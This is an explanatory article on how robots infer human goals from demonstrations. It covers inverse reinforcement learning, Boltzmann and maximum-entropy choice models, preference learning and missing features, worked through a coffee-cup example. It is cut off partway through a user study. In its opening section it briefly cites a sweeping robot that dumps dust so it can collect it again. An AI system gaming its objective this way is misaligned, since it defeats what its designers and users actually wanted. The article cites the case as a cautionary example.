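# How Learned Representations Shape What Robots Infer About Human Goals from Demonstrations

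## What does a robot do when it infers a goal from a demonstration?

In learning from demonstration, a person programs a robot by doing the task in front of it, or by guiding its arm through the motion, rather than by writing the behaviour in code. Roboticists use this method because behaviour is hard to specify. An engineer who specifies a task mathematically has to convert every preference about it into a formula, and a robot that optimises the formula will exploit whatever the engineer left out. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) repeats the field's standard cautionary example, in which a sweeping robot told only to maximise the dust it collects does best by dumping the dust and sweeping it up again. A person who sweeps the floor once shows the robot a good deal about what they want without having to specify it.

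A demonstration gives the robot a recording of a person's motion, but the recording doesn't include the person's goal. To infer the goal from the motion, the robot needs a way to represent candidate goals and a model of how a person with a given goal would move.

### States, policies and rewards

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines the state of a system as a minimal set of variables that, together with the control inputs from now on, determines how the system will evolve, regardless of how it reached that state. Which variables belong in the state depends on the task. Position, orientation and velocity may be enough for a self-driving car in a city, but a racing car's state must also include the engine, tyres and suspension.

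A trajectory is the sequence of states that a robot or a person passes through while doing a task. A demonstration is a trajectory that a person produces to show the robot how to do the task. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each situation. A reward function scores states or trajectories by how good they are. Many roboticists prefer to work with costs, which are negative rewards.

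It isn't obvious that a score can stand in for a goal, since people don't usually experience wanting something as adding up numbers. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some numerical signal. The hypothesis comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to maximise reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts from a person's preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories, and works out exactly what conditions those preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

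Four of their conditions are the classic ones of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory. The person must be able to compare any two prospects, though they may be indifferent between them, and their preferences must not be circular. If they prefer an apple to a banana, they must also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate. And if they rank an outcome between a good one and a bad one, they must find some gamble between the good and the bad exactly as attractive as that outcome. These four conditions guarantee a score, but it may depend on the whole history, which a robot can't in general compute from what it has just sensed. The fifth condition, new in that paper, fixes this. If the same experience is placed before two different histories, the preference between them may weaken by a factor that depends only on that experience,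 but it may not reverse. Preferences meet all five conditions if and only if they can be reproduced by a discount factor and a reward that depends only on the latest step.

Describing a person's preferences with a reward function therefore makes a substantive assumption about them. Someone who finds two outcomes incomparable violates the first condition, and some kinds of risk aversion violate the condition about coin flips. For a task like carrying a cup across a table, the conditions seem mild.

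### Copying the motion or asking what it was for

In reward learning, the robot first infers a reward function that would explain what the person did, then works out its own way of scoring well on it. When the input is demonstrations, this is usually called inverse reinforcement learning, which *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) describes as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In imitation learning, as Bobu and colleagues use the term, the robot learns a policy directly from the demonstrations without inferring a goal, copying what the person did in each state.

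Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that has to learn to drive across a city quickly from an expert's example routes. A robot that copies the expert learns to turn right at a particular intersection, but doesn't learn what to do at intersections the expert never visited. A robot that infers a reward might learn that the expert favours roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which it can also apply to streets outside the examples. Small errors are another problem for copying, because each one takes the robot slightly away from the situations in the demonstrations, and its next action is then likely to be worse. The robot may also be unable to copy some of the demonstrator's actions because their bodies differ. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, sum up the case for rewards by calling the reward function "the most succinct,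 robust, and transferable definition of the task".

To infer a goal, the robot needs a model of how people behave given what they want, and often a lot of data. But many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every action optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstration. Finding a reward under which the person acted optimally is therefore not enough, and the robot also needs a way to judge whether one reward explains the motion better than another.

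### Features

A representation is a function that turns a robot's raw observations, such as camera pixels or joint angles, into quantities called features. The robot uses these features to compute a reward or a policy. Robots rarely compute a reward directly from raw observations.

When a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table, past a laptop and a person sitting nearby, plausible features are the length of the path, the tilt of the cup, and how near the cup comes to the laptop and to the person's body. Each needs an exact definition. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) defines the laptop feature using an imaginary sphere of radius L around the laptop. At every time step the robot computes max(0, L − distance to the laptop), and it adds these values up along the trajectory.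 The total is zero if the path stays outside the sphere, and it increases the deeper the path goes into the sphere and the longer it stays there.

The most common way to build a reward out of features is a weighted sum. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, write it as R(τ) = θᵀφ(τ), where τ is the trajectory, φ(τ) is the list of feature totals along it, and θ is a list of weights, one per feature. Once the features are fixed, a candidate goal is a choice of weights. For example, a heavy penalty on nearness to a laptop describes someone anxious about their laptop, while a weight of zero describes someone who doesn't care. The features may come from an engineer, a learning procedure or a language model. In much of this work the robot takes them as given and estimates only the weights, though *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*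 (2026) treats the general problem as estimating the features and weights together.

Because a route's score is a weighted sum of its feature values, two routes with identical feature values get the same score under every setting of the weights, however different they look to the person at the table.

### From a choice to a probability

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe a demonstration as a choice from a menu that nobody wrote down. The person moved the cup one way and could have moved it in countless others, and the route they took is informative because of the routes they passed over. To use that information the robot needs a probability for each route under each candidate goal. The usual source is the Boltzmann model:

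P(trajectory | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the trajectory under that goal)

Dividing by the sum of the same expression over all available trajectories makes the probabilities add up to one. A trajectory's probability falls exponentially as its cost rises, but high-cost trajectories remain possible, so the robot can cope with a person who wobbles, misjudges a distance or doesn't bother to find the best path. The relative probability of two trajectories depends only on the difference in their costs. At β = 1, a trajectory whose cost is one unit lower than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

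β is the rationality parameter. When β is zero, the person picks at random, and as β grows without limit, they become a perfect optimiser. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues point out that β has no absolute meaning until the overall size of the weights is fixed, because doubling all the weights and halving β leaves every probability unchanged.

The Boltzmann model uses an exponential partly because of its origins. It descends from Luce's choice axiom in mathematical psychology, under which the probability of picking an option equals its desirability divided by the total desirability of all the options. If desirability grows exponentially with reward, this rule becomes the Boltzmann model. The exponential also has more principled derivations. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) built their method on the principle of maximum entropy, which means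 choosing the least committal distribution that fits the known constraints. Here, the constraint is that average feature values match those in the demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues apply the principle to a person who settles for a result that is, on average, within some margin of the best one. They arrive at the same formula, with a lower β for a wider margin.

The last step is Bayes' rule. The robot starts with a prior probability for each candidate goal, multiplies it by the probability of the demonstration under that goal, and rescales so that the results add up to one:

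P(goal | demonstration) ∝ P(demonstration | goal) × P(goal)

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced this treatment of demonstrations. It assigns a probability to every candidate reward instead of selecting one. It also handles the all-zero reward, which makes every route equally likely. The demonstration lowers that reward's probability relative to any candidate that makes the person's actual route more likely than chance.

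### Coffee, a laptop and two routes

Suppose there are only two routes across the table. Route A is direct and passes close to both the laptop and the person. Route B is twice as long and stays clear of both. The robot considers two goals, "short route" and "protect the laptop", and starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. The cost of a route is its length under the first goal, and its length plus twice the laptop nearness under the second.

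| | Length | Laptop nearness | Body nearness | Cost under "short route" | Cost under "protect the laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Route B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The person takes route B. With β = 1, someone who only wanted a short route would take this longer one with probability exp(−2) / (exp(−1) + exp(−2)) = 0.135 / 0.503 = 0.27. Someone who wanted to protect the laptop would take it with probability exp(−2) / (exp(−5) + exp(−2)) = 0.95. The priors are equal and cancel, so the probability of "protect the laptop" is now 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.27) = 0.78.

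A second demonstration of route B would raise that to 0.93. If the person had taken route A instead, the robot would have assigned a probability of 0.94 to "short route" after one demonstration. Route A is stronger evidence because taking it is a much worse mistake for someone guarding a laptop than taking route B is for someone in a hurry.

The robot can then plan by choosing the route with the lowest expected cost given its beliefs. On this table it would have picked route B even before the demonstration, so the inference changes nothing. On another table, the direct route is the same but the detour has length 4. With even odds on the two goals, the direct route has an expected cost of 3 and the robot takes it. With the probability of 0.78 inferred from the demonstration, that expected cost rises to 4.12 and the robot takes the detour. Inferring goals is useful because a demonstration on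 one table can change what the robot does on another.

How much to trust the 0.78 depends on the robot's starting probabilities and the choice of β, neither of which the demonstration supplies. A robot that had started with 0.9 on "short route" would have ended up with only 0.28 on "protect the laptop". The choice of β matters as much. At β = 5 the same demonstration gives 0.99, and at β = 0.1 it gives 0.55, barely better than chance. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating β is more damaging than underestimating it, which makes sense because the robot then treats accidental movements as strong evidence of what the person wants.

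People also depart from the model in ways that aren't random. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that a robot that treats a systematically biased person as merely noisy can end up worse off than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. It also found that a robot with the correct model of the bias can learn more than it would from a perfectly rational person. People sometimes depart from the model deliberately, to help. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016, posted online in 2026), participants who were showing a task chose paths that made their goal easier to distinguish from the alternatives, even when simply reaching the goal would have revealed it.

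The robot's inference also depends on which alternative routes it considers. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked people online to choose a path across a grid. With one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. When a second group was given two more, nearly identical, paths on the right, 41% still went left. The Boltzmann model predicted 23%, because it counts every variant as a separate option. The second group had only 37 people, but the flaw follows from the model's arithmetic, so showing it doesn't require a large sample. Adding two near-copies of route B to the coffee example lowers the 0.78 to 0.65, although the person has done exactly the same thing. A real arm has a continuum of possible routes, so the robot has to work with a sample of them (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues used 1,500), and the sample affects what it infers.

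These are all reasons to doubt how strongly the robot should favour protecting the laptop over taking the short route. A separate problem is that the robot had no feature for body nearness, although the table lists it, so neither candidate goal could include it. Route A passes as close to the person as it does to the laptop. Someone who cared nothing for the laptop but wanted hot coffee kept away from their body, with a cost of length plus twice the body nearness, would also have taken route B with probability 0.95. The robot would have made the same calculation and put the same 0.78 on "protect the laptop", because that was the only reason for a detour it could represent.

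## Which methods turn human input into a goal, and where does the representation enter?

The coffee robot gave "protect the laptop" a probability of 0.78 because its representation left out the person's body. It used Bayesian inference over a short list of goals, which is one of several methods roboticists use. These methods differ in the input they need and in whether they produce a policy or a reward. They all work from a representation, and none can respond to a difference it leaves out.

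### Copying actions

Behavioural cloning is the most direct form of imitation learning. Each moment of a demonstration pairs a situation with the action the person took in it. The robot uses these pairs to fit a policy that predicts the action from the situation, much as one would fit an image classifier to labelled photographs, and it needs no model of how people choose.

When a robot learns a policy by copying a person's actions, its representation is the input to that policy. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu and colleagues point out that the person acts on their own representation of the scene. Copying therefore works only if the robot's representation lets it recover whatever the person was responding to.

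When it can't, the robot averages. Suppose the laptop sits sometimes to the left of the direct line across the table and sometimes to the right, and the person always steers 10 cm away from it. If the robot represents the cup's position but not the laptop's, it has two sets of examples for what is, to it, a single situation. In half of them the right action is 10 cm to the left, and in the other half 10 cm to the right. A policy that minimises squared error goes straight ahead, which nobody demonstrated. A policy that outputs probabilities steers left half the time and right half the time, so it often steers towards the laptop. With enough data, the general rule is

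π(a | z) = Σ P(s | z) × π_person(a | s)

where z is what the robot represents, and the sum runs over all the situations s that the representation merges into z. The cloned policy is an average of what the person did in those situations, weighted by how often each came up.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show the effect in simulation. They divided grids of 128 by 128 cells into 64 square blocks each and put rewards in a few of the blocks. One of their cloned policies used the same action probabilities in every cell of a block, set to how often the expert took each action there. Another always took the expert's most common action in the block. Neither reached the expert's performance, because the best move varies from cell to cell within a block and both policies treat all cells in a block alike. Treating every cell separately avoids the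 averaging, but the robot then has no data for cells the expert never visited, and in Abbeel and Ng's version it moved at random there.

Abbeel and Ng also used the same 64 blocks as features for a reward, and the robot came close to the expert after only a few demonstrations. The reward was constant within each block, although the best action varied. So a representation can be too coarse for a policy but still good enough for a reward, as long as the robot can plan using the full state.

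### Matching the expert's features

Many rewards fit the same behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* had already addressed this problem with a heuristic, choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies. Abbeel and Ng aimed only for behaviour as good as the demonstrator's, without trying to identify the right reward.

Their method relies on a quantity called the feature expectations. The robot adds up each feature along a trajectory, giving later steps less weight, and averages the totals over many trajectories. If the true reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's expected score is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations. Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore score equally under any weights at all, and the robot can do as well as the expert without knowing what the expert's weights are. It proceeds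 as follows:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

When the loop stops, some random mixture of the collected policies has feature expectations within the tolerance of the expert's. Because the weights are limited to a total size of one, the mixture's score is also within that tolerance of the expert's score.

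The guarantee weakens if the true reward contains something that no weighting of the features can reproduce, because the bound on the robot's shortfall grows in proportion to the largest such error. The bound is reassuring when the features are slightly off, but much less so when they omit a person's body and the cup holds hot coffee.

Abbeel and Ng also tried the method in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the robot observed 15 features covering the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. The robot's driving looked like the demonstration in all five styles. The learned weight on colliding was −0.08 for the style that avoided collisions and +0.23 for the style that hit as many cars as possible. In a third style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars, crashing into those in the way. The weight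 on colliding was then only 0.009, compared with 0.81 for being in the middle lane. These weights make sense for each style, although the theory doesn't guarantee this.

### What counts as evidence

Feature matching leaves a choice open, because many different mixtures of policies have the same feature expectations. Ziebart and colleagues settled it with the principle of maximum entropy, which leads to the Boltzmann model from the coffee example. For a linear reward, with β absorbed into the weights, the probability of a trajectory is

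P(τ | θ) = exp(θ·φ(τ)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·φ(τ′)) over every trajectory τ′ the person could have taken. The robot looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. Writing φ̄ for the average feature totals of the demonstrations, the average log-probability of a demonstration is

L(θ) = θ·φ̄ − log Z(θ)

To improve the weights, the robot needs the gradient of L, the direction in which it increases fastest. The first term contributes φ̄. Differentiating log Z(θ) gives the sum of φ(τ′) exp(θ·φ(τ′)) divided by Z(θ), which is the average of the features under the model's own probabilities. So

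gradient = φ̄ − (the features the model expects)

If the demonstrations stay further from the laptop than the model predicts, the robot increases the penalty on nearness. It stops adjusting the penalty when the demonstrated and predicted nearness match, which also satisfies feature matching in Abbeel and Ng's sense.

In the earlier coffee example, route A has length 1 and laptop nearness 2, and route B has length 2 and laptop nearness 0. If the person takes route B in three out of four demonstrations, the average laptop nearness is 0.5. The robot fixes the penalty on length at 1 and starts with no penalty on nearness. It then predicts route A 73% of the time, which gives an expected nearness of 1.46. This is higher than the demonstrated 0.5, so the robot raises the nearness penalty. At a penalty of 1.05, it predicts route A 25% of the time, so the expected nearness is 0.5 and the gradient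 is zero.

If all four demonstrations had taken route B, the penalty would have kept rising without limit, because no finite penalty reduces the expected nearness to exactly zero. In practice, the robot also needs something to keep the weights from growing too large, such as a prior or a penalty on their size.

The demonstrations appear in L(θ) only through φ̄. Suppose one person carries the cup past a window and another carries it past a sleeping child. If both start from the same place with the same alternatives and their feature totals are equal, the robot learns the same thing from each. More data doesn't help, because a thousand demonstrations that differ only in ways the features ignore are equivalent to one demonstration repeated a thousand times. Changing the prior doesn't help either, because Bayes' rule multiplies it by the same likelihood in both cases.

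With a linear reward, the robot uses only the average of each feature across demonstrations. One demonstration with a laptop nearness of 0 and another with a nearness of 2 are therefore equivalent to two demonstrations with a nearness of 1. The spread between demonstrations could indicate whether the person was paying attention to the laptop, so Merker and colleagues compute it separately. If the reward is a nonlinear function of the features, the robot has to keep each trajectory's feature values, but it still uses nothing else about the trajectory.

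Giving the coffee robot the missing feature wouldn't have been enough by itself. On that table, laptop nearness equals body nearness on each route, so their gradients are identical. Starting from zero, the robot would split the penalty evenly, at about 0.52 each, but any split adding up to 1.05 would fit just as well. To distinguish the two features, the robot needs a table where their values differ.

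Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They collected more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 drivers and described each route using 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. They couldn't list every route through a network of over 300,000 road segments, so they computed the expected features with a recursion that works backwards from the destination and then forwards from the start. On 7,403 held-out trips, the predicted route covered 79% of the distance the driver actually took, a fairly modest improvement on the 72% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. Some of the remaining 21% is presumably noise, and some must reflect things drivers care about that aren't among the 22 counts, but the model treats all of it as noise.

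### A probability for every reward

The basic version of Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method uses no features. Each state has its own unknown reward, and the robot estimates how probable each complete list of rewards is. It can't calculate this exactly, so it repeatedly proposes small changes to a list and accepts or rejects them in a way that makes it visit more probable lists more often. If the robot then has to act, the best policy is the one that is optimal for the average of those lists.

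A separate reward for every state can express any reward that depends only on the current state, but learning the reward of one state gives the robot little information about others. A robot that learned to keep a cup away from a laptop would not carry that over when someone moved the laptop, unless the prior linked the states before and after the move. Ramachandran and Amir designed such a prior for adventure games in which a player explores a dungeon. They described each state by its features, such as the player's position and whether a door is locked, and treated states as neighbours if their descriptions were nearly the same. The prior made neighbouring states likely to have similar rewards. The representation therefore determines how far the robot generalises, even though the reward function isn't built from features.

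Their model of the person is also slightly different. It scores each action by the best total reward available after taking it, and applies the exponential rule at every step rather than once to the whole route. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. Their own model gives each route a probability of one third, while the step-by-step model gives 50% to the route that branches off alone and 25% to each of the others. Under the step-by-step model, two demonstrations with identical feature totals can affect the inferred reward differently if they passed different forks, but a feature the robot lacks still can't influence that reward.

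### Comparisons and corrections

People often find it easier to say which of two trajectories they prefer than to produce a good one. The usual model of their answers is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, write as

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where r is a trajectory's total reward. This is the Boltzmann model with a menu of two. The coffee example had only two routes, so its arithmetic carries over unchanged.

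For a linear reward, the gradient from one such answer is (1 − P) × (φ(B) − φ(A)), where P is the probability the robot had given to the answer it received. The robot therefore learns from the difference between the two trajectories' features, and it learns more when it had thought the answer unlikely. If the features are equal, the gradient is zero and P is one half under every choice of weights, even though the person may have a strong and sensible preference.

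Comparisons have a practical advantage over demonstrations. The robot supplies both options, so the rejected alternative is known, and the robot doesn't need to sum over every route the person might have taken.

Physical corrections lie somewhere between the two. A person pushes the arm while it is moving, and the robot has to infer which trajectory the person wanted. It can treat this corrected trajectory as preferred to the one it had planned, and shift its reward weights in proportion to φ(corrected) − φ(planned). This update is the maximum entropy gradient with the features of a single planned trajectory in place of the model's expected features. *MEReQ* (2024) uses the full gradient for interventions, a related input in which a person takes over when the robot is doing something wrong.

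One push usually changes several features. Moving the cup from route A to route B reduces laptop nearness by 2 and increases length by 1. If the robot can adjust every weight, it raises the penalty on nearness and also lowers the penalty on length. It treats the push as evidence that the person minds long routes less than it had assumed, which may be true but wasn't why they pushed.

### Letting a network find the features

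The methods so far assume that someone has written the features down. A neural network can instead learn a reward directly from the robot's raw inputs. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) extended the maximum entropy method in this way. The gradient still compares an average over the demonstrations with an average over the alternatives. When the cost is linear, the features are what is averaged, because each feature is the derivative of the cost with respect to its weight. A network replaces the features with the derivatives of the cost with respect to its own parameters, and these derivatives change as the network learns.

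The robot estimates the second average from trajectories it has tried. In each round, it runs its current policy, adjusts the cost function to lower the cost of the demonstrations relative to its own attempts, and improves the policy under the new cost. As the policy improves, the robot's attempts become more like plausible human behaviour, so comparing them with the demonstrations is more informative.

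Finn and colleagues gave a two-armed PR2 robot 25 to 30 demonstrations of each of two tasks. In the first, it learned to place a plate in a dish rack and succeeded every time, whereas their own hand-written cost had produced a motion so aggressive that it cracked a plate. In the second, the robot poured almonds from one cup into another. It succeeded 84.7% of the time when the cost was a neural network, and never when the cost was a simpler function of the same inputs.

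These results show that a network can express goals that a simple formula can't, but they are weaker evidence that the robot had learned what pouring is for. Success reached 84.7% when the robot kept updating the cost while practising with the target cup in its new position. When Finn and colleagues froze the learned cost and trained a new policy on it, success fell to 34%. They suggest keeping the policy and discarding the cost in such cases. That works, but the main argument for learning a reward was that it would transfer to new situations.

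Part of the representation also came from outside the network. For the dish rack, the network's input was the position and velocity of the gripper relative to the target slot, so a person had already decided what mattered. For pouring, the input also included visual features that a separate network had learned from camera images. Finn and colleagues also tried learning the cost directly from pixels, but found the problem "too underdetermined to succeed".

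Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train two components against each other. A classifier learns to distinguish steps in the demonstrations from steps the robot generated, and the robot's policy learns to produce steps that the classifier mistakes for the demonstrator's. The classifier has a special form. Its estimate that a step came from the demonstrator is

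D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

where π(a | s) is the probability that the robot's policy gives to the action, and f is a learned function from which the robot can extract a reward.

If f can depend freely on both the state and the action, training pushes it towards measuring how good each action is in the training environment. Used as a reward, this measure mostly amounts to "do what the expert did", and in several of Fu and colleagues' experiments it failed when the environment changed. To fix this, they split f into a reward that depends only on the state and a second term that absorbs the effects of planning ahead. This version matched a leading imitation method on ordinary tasks and did far better when the environment changed. Leaving actions out of the reward's representation helped because it stopped the reward from memorising them.

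### Written features or end-to-end learning

End-to-end learning goes straight from raw inputs to a reward or a policy, with no separate step for choosing features. It is attractive because nobody has to anticipate everything a person might care about. In principle, a camera image already shows the laptop, the person's body and the sleeping child.

This is difficult because the robot must then use the same few demonstrations to learn both what to look at and how much each feature matters. With written features, it only has to learn how much each one matters, which for the coffee task means choosing two or three numbers. In Finn and colleagues' simulated tasks, the robot had to learn what to look at as well, using networks with between 3,000 and 16,000 parameters. Adding more written features can also require more demonstrations. In Abbeel and Ng's analysis, the number of demonstrations that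 guarantees good performance grows slightly faster than the number of features, and in their grids the robot needed fewer demonstrations when they told it in advance which blocks had rewards. In their review, Bobu and colleagues say that good end-to-end performance across varied conditions may require thousands of demonstrations per task.

Many reward functions can fit thirty demonstrations recorded at one table, with one mug and one person always seated on the same side. Which one a neural network learns depends more on its architecture and training than on what the person wants. Hand-written features reduce the number of ways the robot can misinterpret the demonstrations, but if the list omits a feature that matters, more demonstrations won't add it.

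Roboticists still use both behavioural cloning and reward learning. Vision-language-action models are large pretrained networks that take images and an instruction and output robot actions. Developers train them mainly by behavioural cloning, having them predict the actions in far more demonstrations than a single user could provide. Reward learning with explicit features remains common in research on individual preferences. Merker and colleagues used a weighted form of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning on a real Franka arm in 2026, and Gammelli and colleagues teach the standard form in their textbook of the same year. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) also builds on the maximum entropy method. Researchers still use the adversarial approach too, for instance to estimate the reward for a controller in *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward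 Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026).

### The routes the person didn't take

The representation can also enter through Z(θ), the sum over alternatives. As the near-copies of route B showed, the Boltzmann model's inference changes when the alternatives include variants of the same route. To correct for that, a robot needs a measure of similarity to tell which routes are variants of each other.

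In *LESS is More*, Bobu and colleagues measure similarity using the features. Their choice model, LESS, divides each trajectory's usual score by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

P(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)) / Σ s(φ(τ), φ(τ′))

The function s is largest when two trajectories have the same features and decreases smoothly as their features become more different. Trajectories with identical features share the probability that a single option would have. In the coffee example, the copies of route B then count as one route, and the answer returns to 0.78.

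In the experiment with paths across a grid, LESS predicted that the extra paths on the right wouldn't change the share of people going left. The share was slightly lower, so LESS's prediction was much closer than the Boltzmann model's, but the experiment had too few participants to show that LESS is right.

The correction matters for inference because crowding affects how much a robot learns from a demonstration. Under the Boltzmann model, the robot learns too little from a route that resembles many other good routes, because the model gives that route a low probability, and too much from an unusual route, such as one that squeezes between two obstacles. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a mug, and repeated each inference with ten different random samples of alternatives. For single demonstrations of keeping the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent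 conclusions than the Boltzmann model when the samples contained 100 alternatives or fewer, and the two were equally consistent with 300 or more. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent for the smallest samples. These results don't show which model was more accurate, because the participants' true rewards were unknown.

LESS also needs features that capture which options people see as similar, even when those features don't affect the reward. In the grid experiment, which side of the obstacle a path took didn't affect how good it was, but people seem to have grouped the paths by side anyway. A robot whose only feature was path length would treat all four good paths as identical and give each of them 25%, as the Boltzmann model does for equally good paths. So a list of features that is complete for the reward can still be incomplete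 for predicting what people choose, and the robot will then misjudge how much their choices reveal.

Bobu and colleagues tested LESS with simulated people who grouped paths by their average position, a feature the robot lacked. LESS still recovered the reward better than the Boltzmann model did. But the simulated people followed the LESS rule, which favours LESS, and the researchers took the result "with a grain of salt". If the missing feature made every path look distinct to the person, their choices would approach the Boltzmann pattern, and a robot using LESS could do worse than one using the Boltzmann model.

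## What happens when the robot has no feature for what the person cares about?

Suppose the person who took route B doesn't care about the laptop and was keeping the hot coffee away from their body. The next day they sit somewhere else and give a second demonstration. The short route, C, now passes close to the laptop and well clear of the person. The long route, D, avoids the laptop but passes close to the person. The person takes route C.

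| | Length | Laptop nearness | Body nearness | Cost under "short route" | Cost under "protect the laptop" | Cost under "protect the body" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route C | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Route D | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

With β = 1, someone who wanted a short route would take route C with probability 0.73, and someone protecting the laptop would take it with probability 0.05. For route B, the probabilities were 0.27 and 0.95. Multiplying the probabilities for the two routes gives the demonstrations a joint probability of 0.197 under "short route" and 0.045 under "protect the laptop". A robot without the body feature therefore gives "short route" a probability of 0.81, although it favoured "protect the laptop" the day before and the person wanted the same thing on both days.

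Suppose the robot also has the missing goal, "protect the body", as a third candidate. Under this goal, the person would take route C with probability 0.99, and route B with probability 0.95 as before. If the robot starts with equal probabilities for the three goals, it ends up assigning the true goal a probability of 0.80.

Without the body feature, the robot also acts differently. Back at the table with routes A and B, it calculates an expected cost of about 1.75 for route A and 2 for route B, so it takes route A. This carries the coffee close to the person, who had demonstrated route B at that same table. The robot would have taken route B before any demonstrations, so two good demonstrations made its behavior there worse.

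### Why a probability for every goal doesn't help

The robot's hypothesis space is the set of reward functions it can consider. The space is misspecified if it doesn't contain the person's true reward function. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu and colleagues consider it unrealistic to specify in advance every feature that may matter to a person, so designers should expect some misspecification.

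A robot that keeps a probability for every goal on its list can assign a high probability to one of them even when none is right. Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities to add up to one each time, so they don't show whether every goal explains the demonstrations badly. The 0.81 means only that "short route" explains the two demonstrations about four times as well as "protect the laptop".

More data makes the problem worse. If the person gives the same pair of demonstrations five times, the robot's probability for "short route" rises to 0.999. Yet someone who chose by coin toss would be about three times as likely to make those ten choices as someone who wanted a short route.

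Letting the robot consider every possible pair of weights on length and laptop nearness would not help either, because no pair makes both choices best. Choosing B over A adds one unit of length and removes two units of laptop nearness, so B is better only if the weights penalize two units of laptop nearness more than one unit of length. Choosing C over D does the reverse, so C is better only if the weights penalize two units of laptop nearness less than one unit of length.

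### Inferring β together with the goal

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification*, Bobu and colleagues propose that the robot should also estimate how well any of its goals can explain what the person did. They do this with the rationality parameter. Instead of fixing β in advance, the robot treats it as a second unknown and updates a joint belief:

P(goal, β | demonstration) ∝ P(demonstration | goal, β) × P(goal, β)

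If the person's behaviour serves some goal well, that goal fits best at a high β. If it seems to serve every goal poorly, all the goals fit best at a low β. Bobu and colleagues call β the robot's "situational confidence" in its interpretation.

In the coffee example, a person choosing at random (β = 0) takes each route half the time, so the two demonstrations have a joint probability of 0.25. Neither wrong goal can exceed that. The two choices trade length against laptop nearness in exactly opposite ways, so a wrong goal that gives route B a probability of p must give route C a probability of 1 − p. The product p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, which it reaches only when β = 0. "Protect the body" also gives 0.25 at β = 0, but it gives 0.95 at β = 1 and approaches 1 as β increases. The robot can use that difference to detect that something is missing.

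Bobu and colleagues use nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. If the robot uses those values, starts with equal probabilities, and scales the weights of both wrong goals to the same overall size, it gives "short route" a probability of 0.51 instead of 0.81. It also puts 82% of its probability on the four lowest values of β. The robot has learned almost nothing about which goal is right, which is appropriate because both are wrong.

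How a robot should respond to a low β depends on its job. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with a person could stop and ask for clarification when the most probable β for every goal is below a threshold. A robot that receives occasional corrections could ignore the ones it can't explain and carry on. A robot can also plan for the lowest expected cost under its updated belief, which changes little when β is low.

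Ignoring the person isn't always safe, though. With 0.51 on "short route", the coffee robot acts as it would have without any demonstrations. It takes route B on the first table and route D, past the person's body, on the second. The robot with β fixed at 1 would have taken route C on the second table, which is right, although for the wrong reason. Estimating β limits the damage from misunderstood demonstrations, but the robot still has no way to protect the person's body.

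### Four cases with a real arm

Bobu and colleagues tested the idea with 12 people, who guided a seven-joint JACO arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to just above a table, across a laptop. The robot had three features (efficiency, distance from the table and nearness to the laptop) and considered 19 combinations of weights. The researchers knew in each case whether the robot had the relevant feature because they told participants what to prioritise.

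When participants kept the cup away from the laptop, the robot had the feature it needed. It inferred the correct weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations, taken individually. The other two came too close to the laptop. Pooling all 12 still gave the correct weights, but the most probable β was around 1, compared with 100 for one of the best demonstrations.

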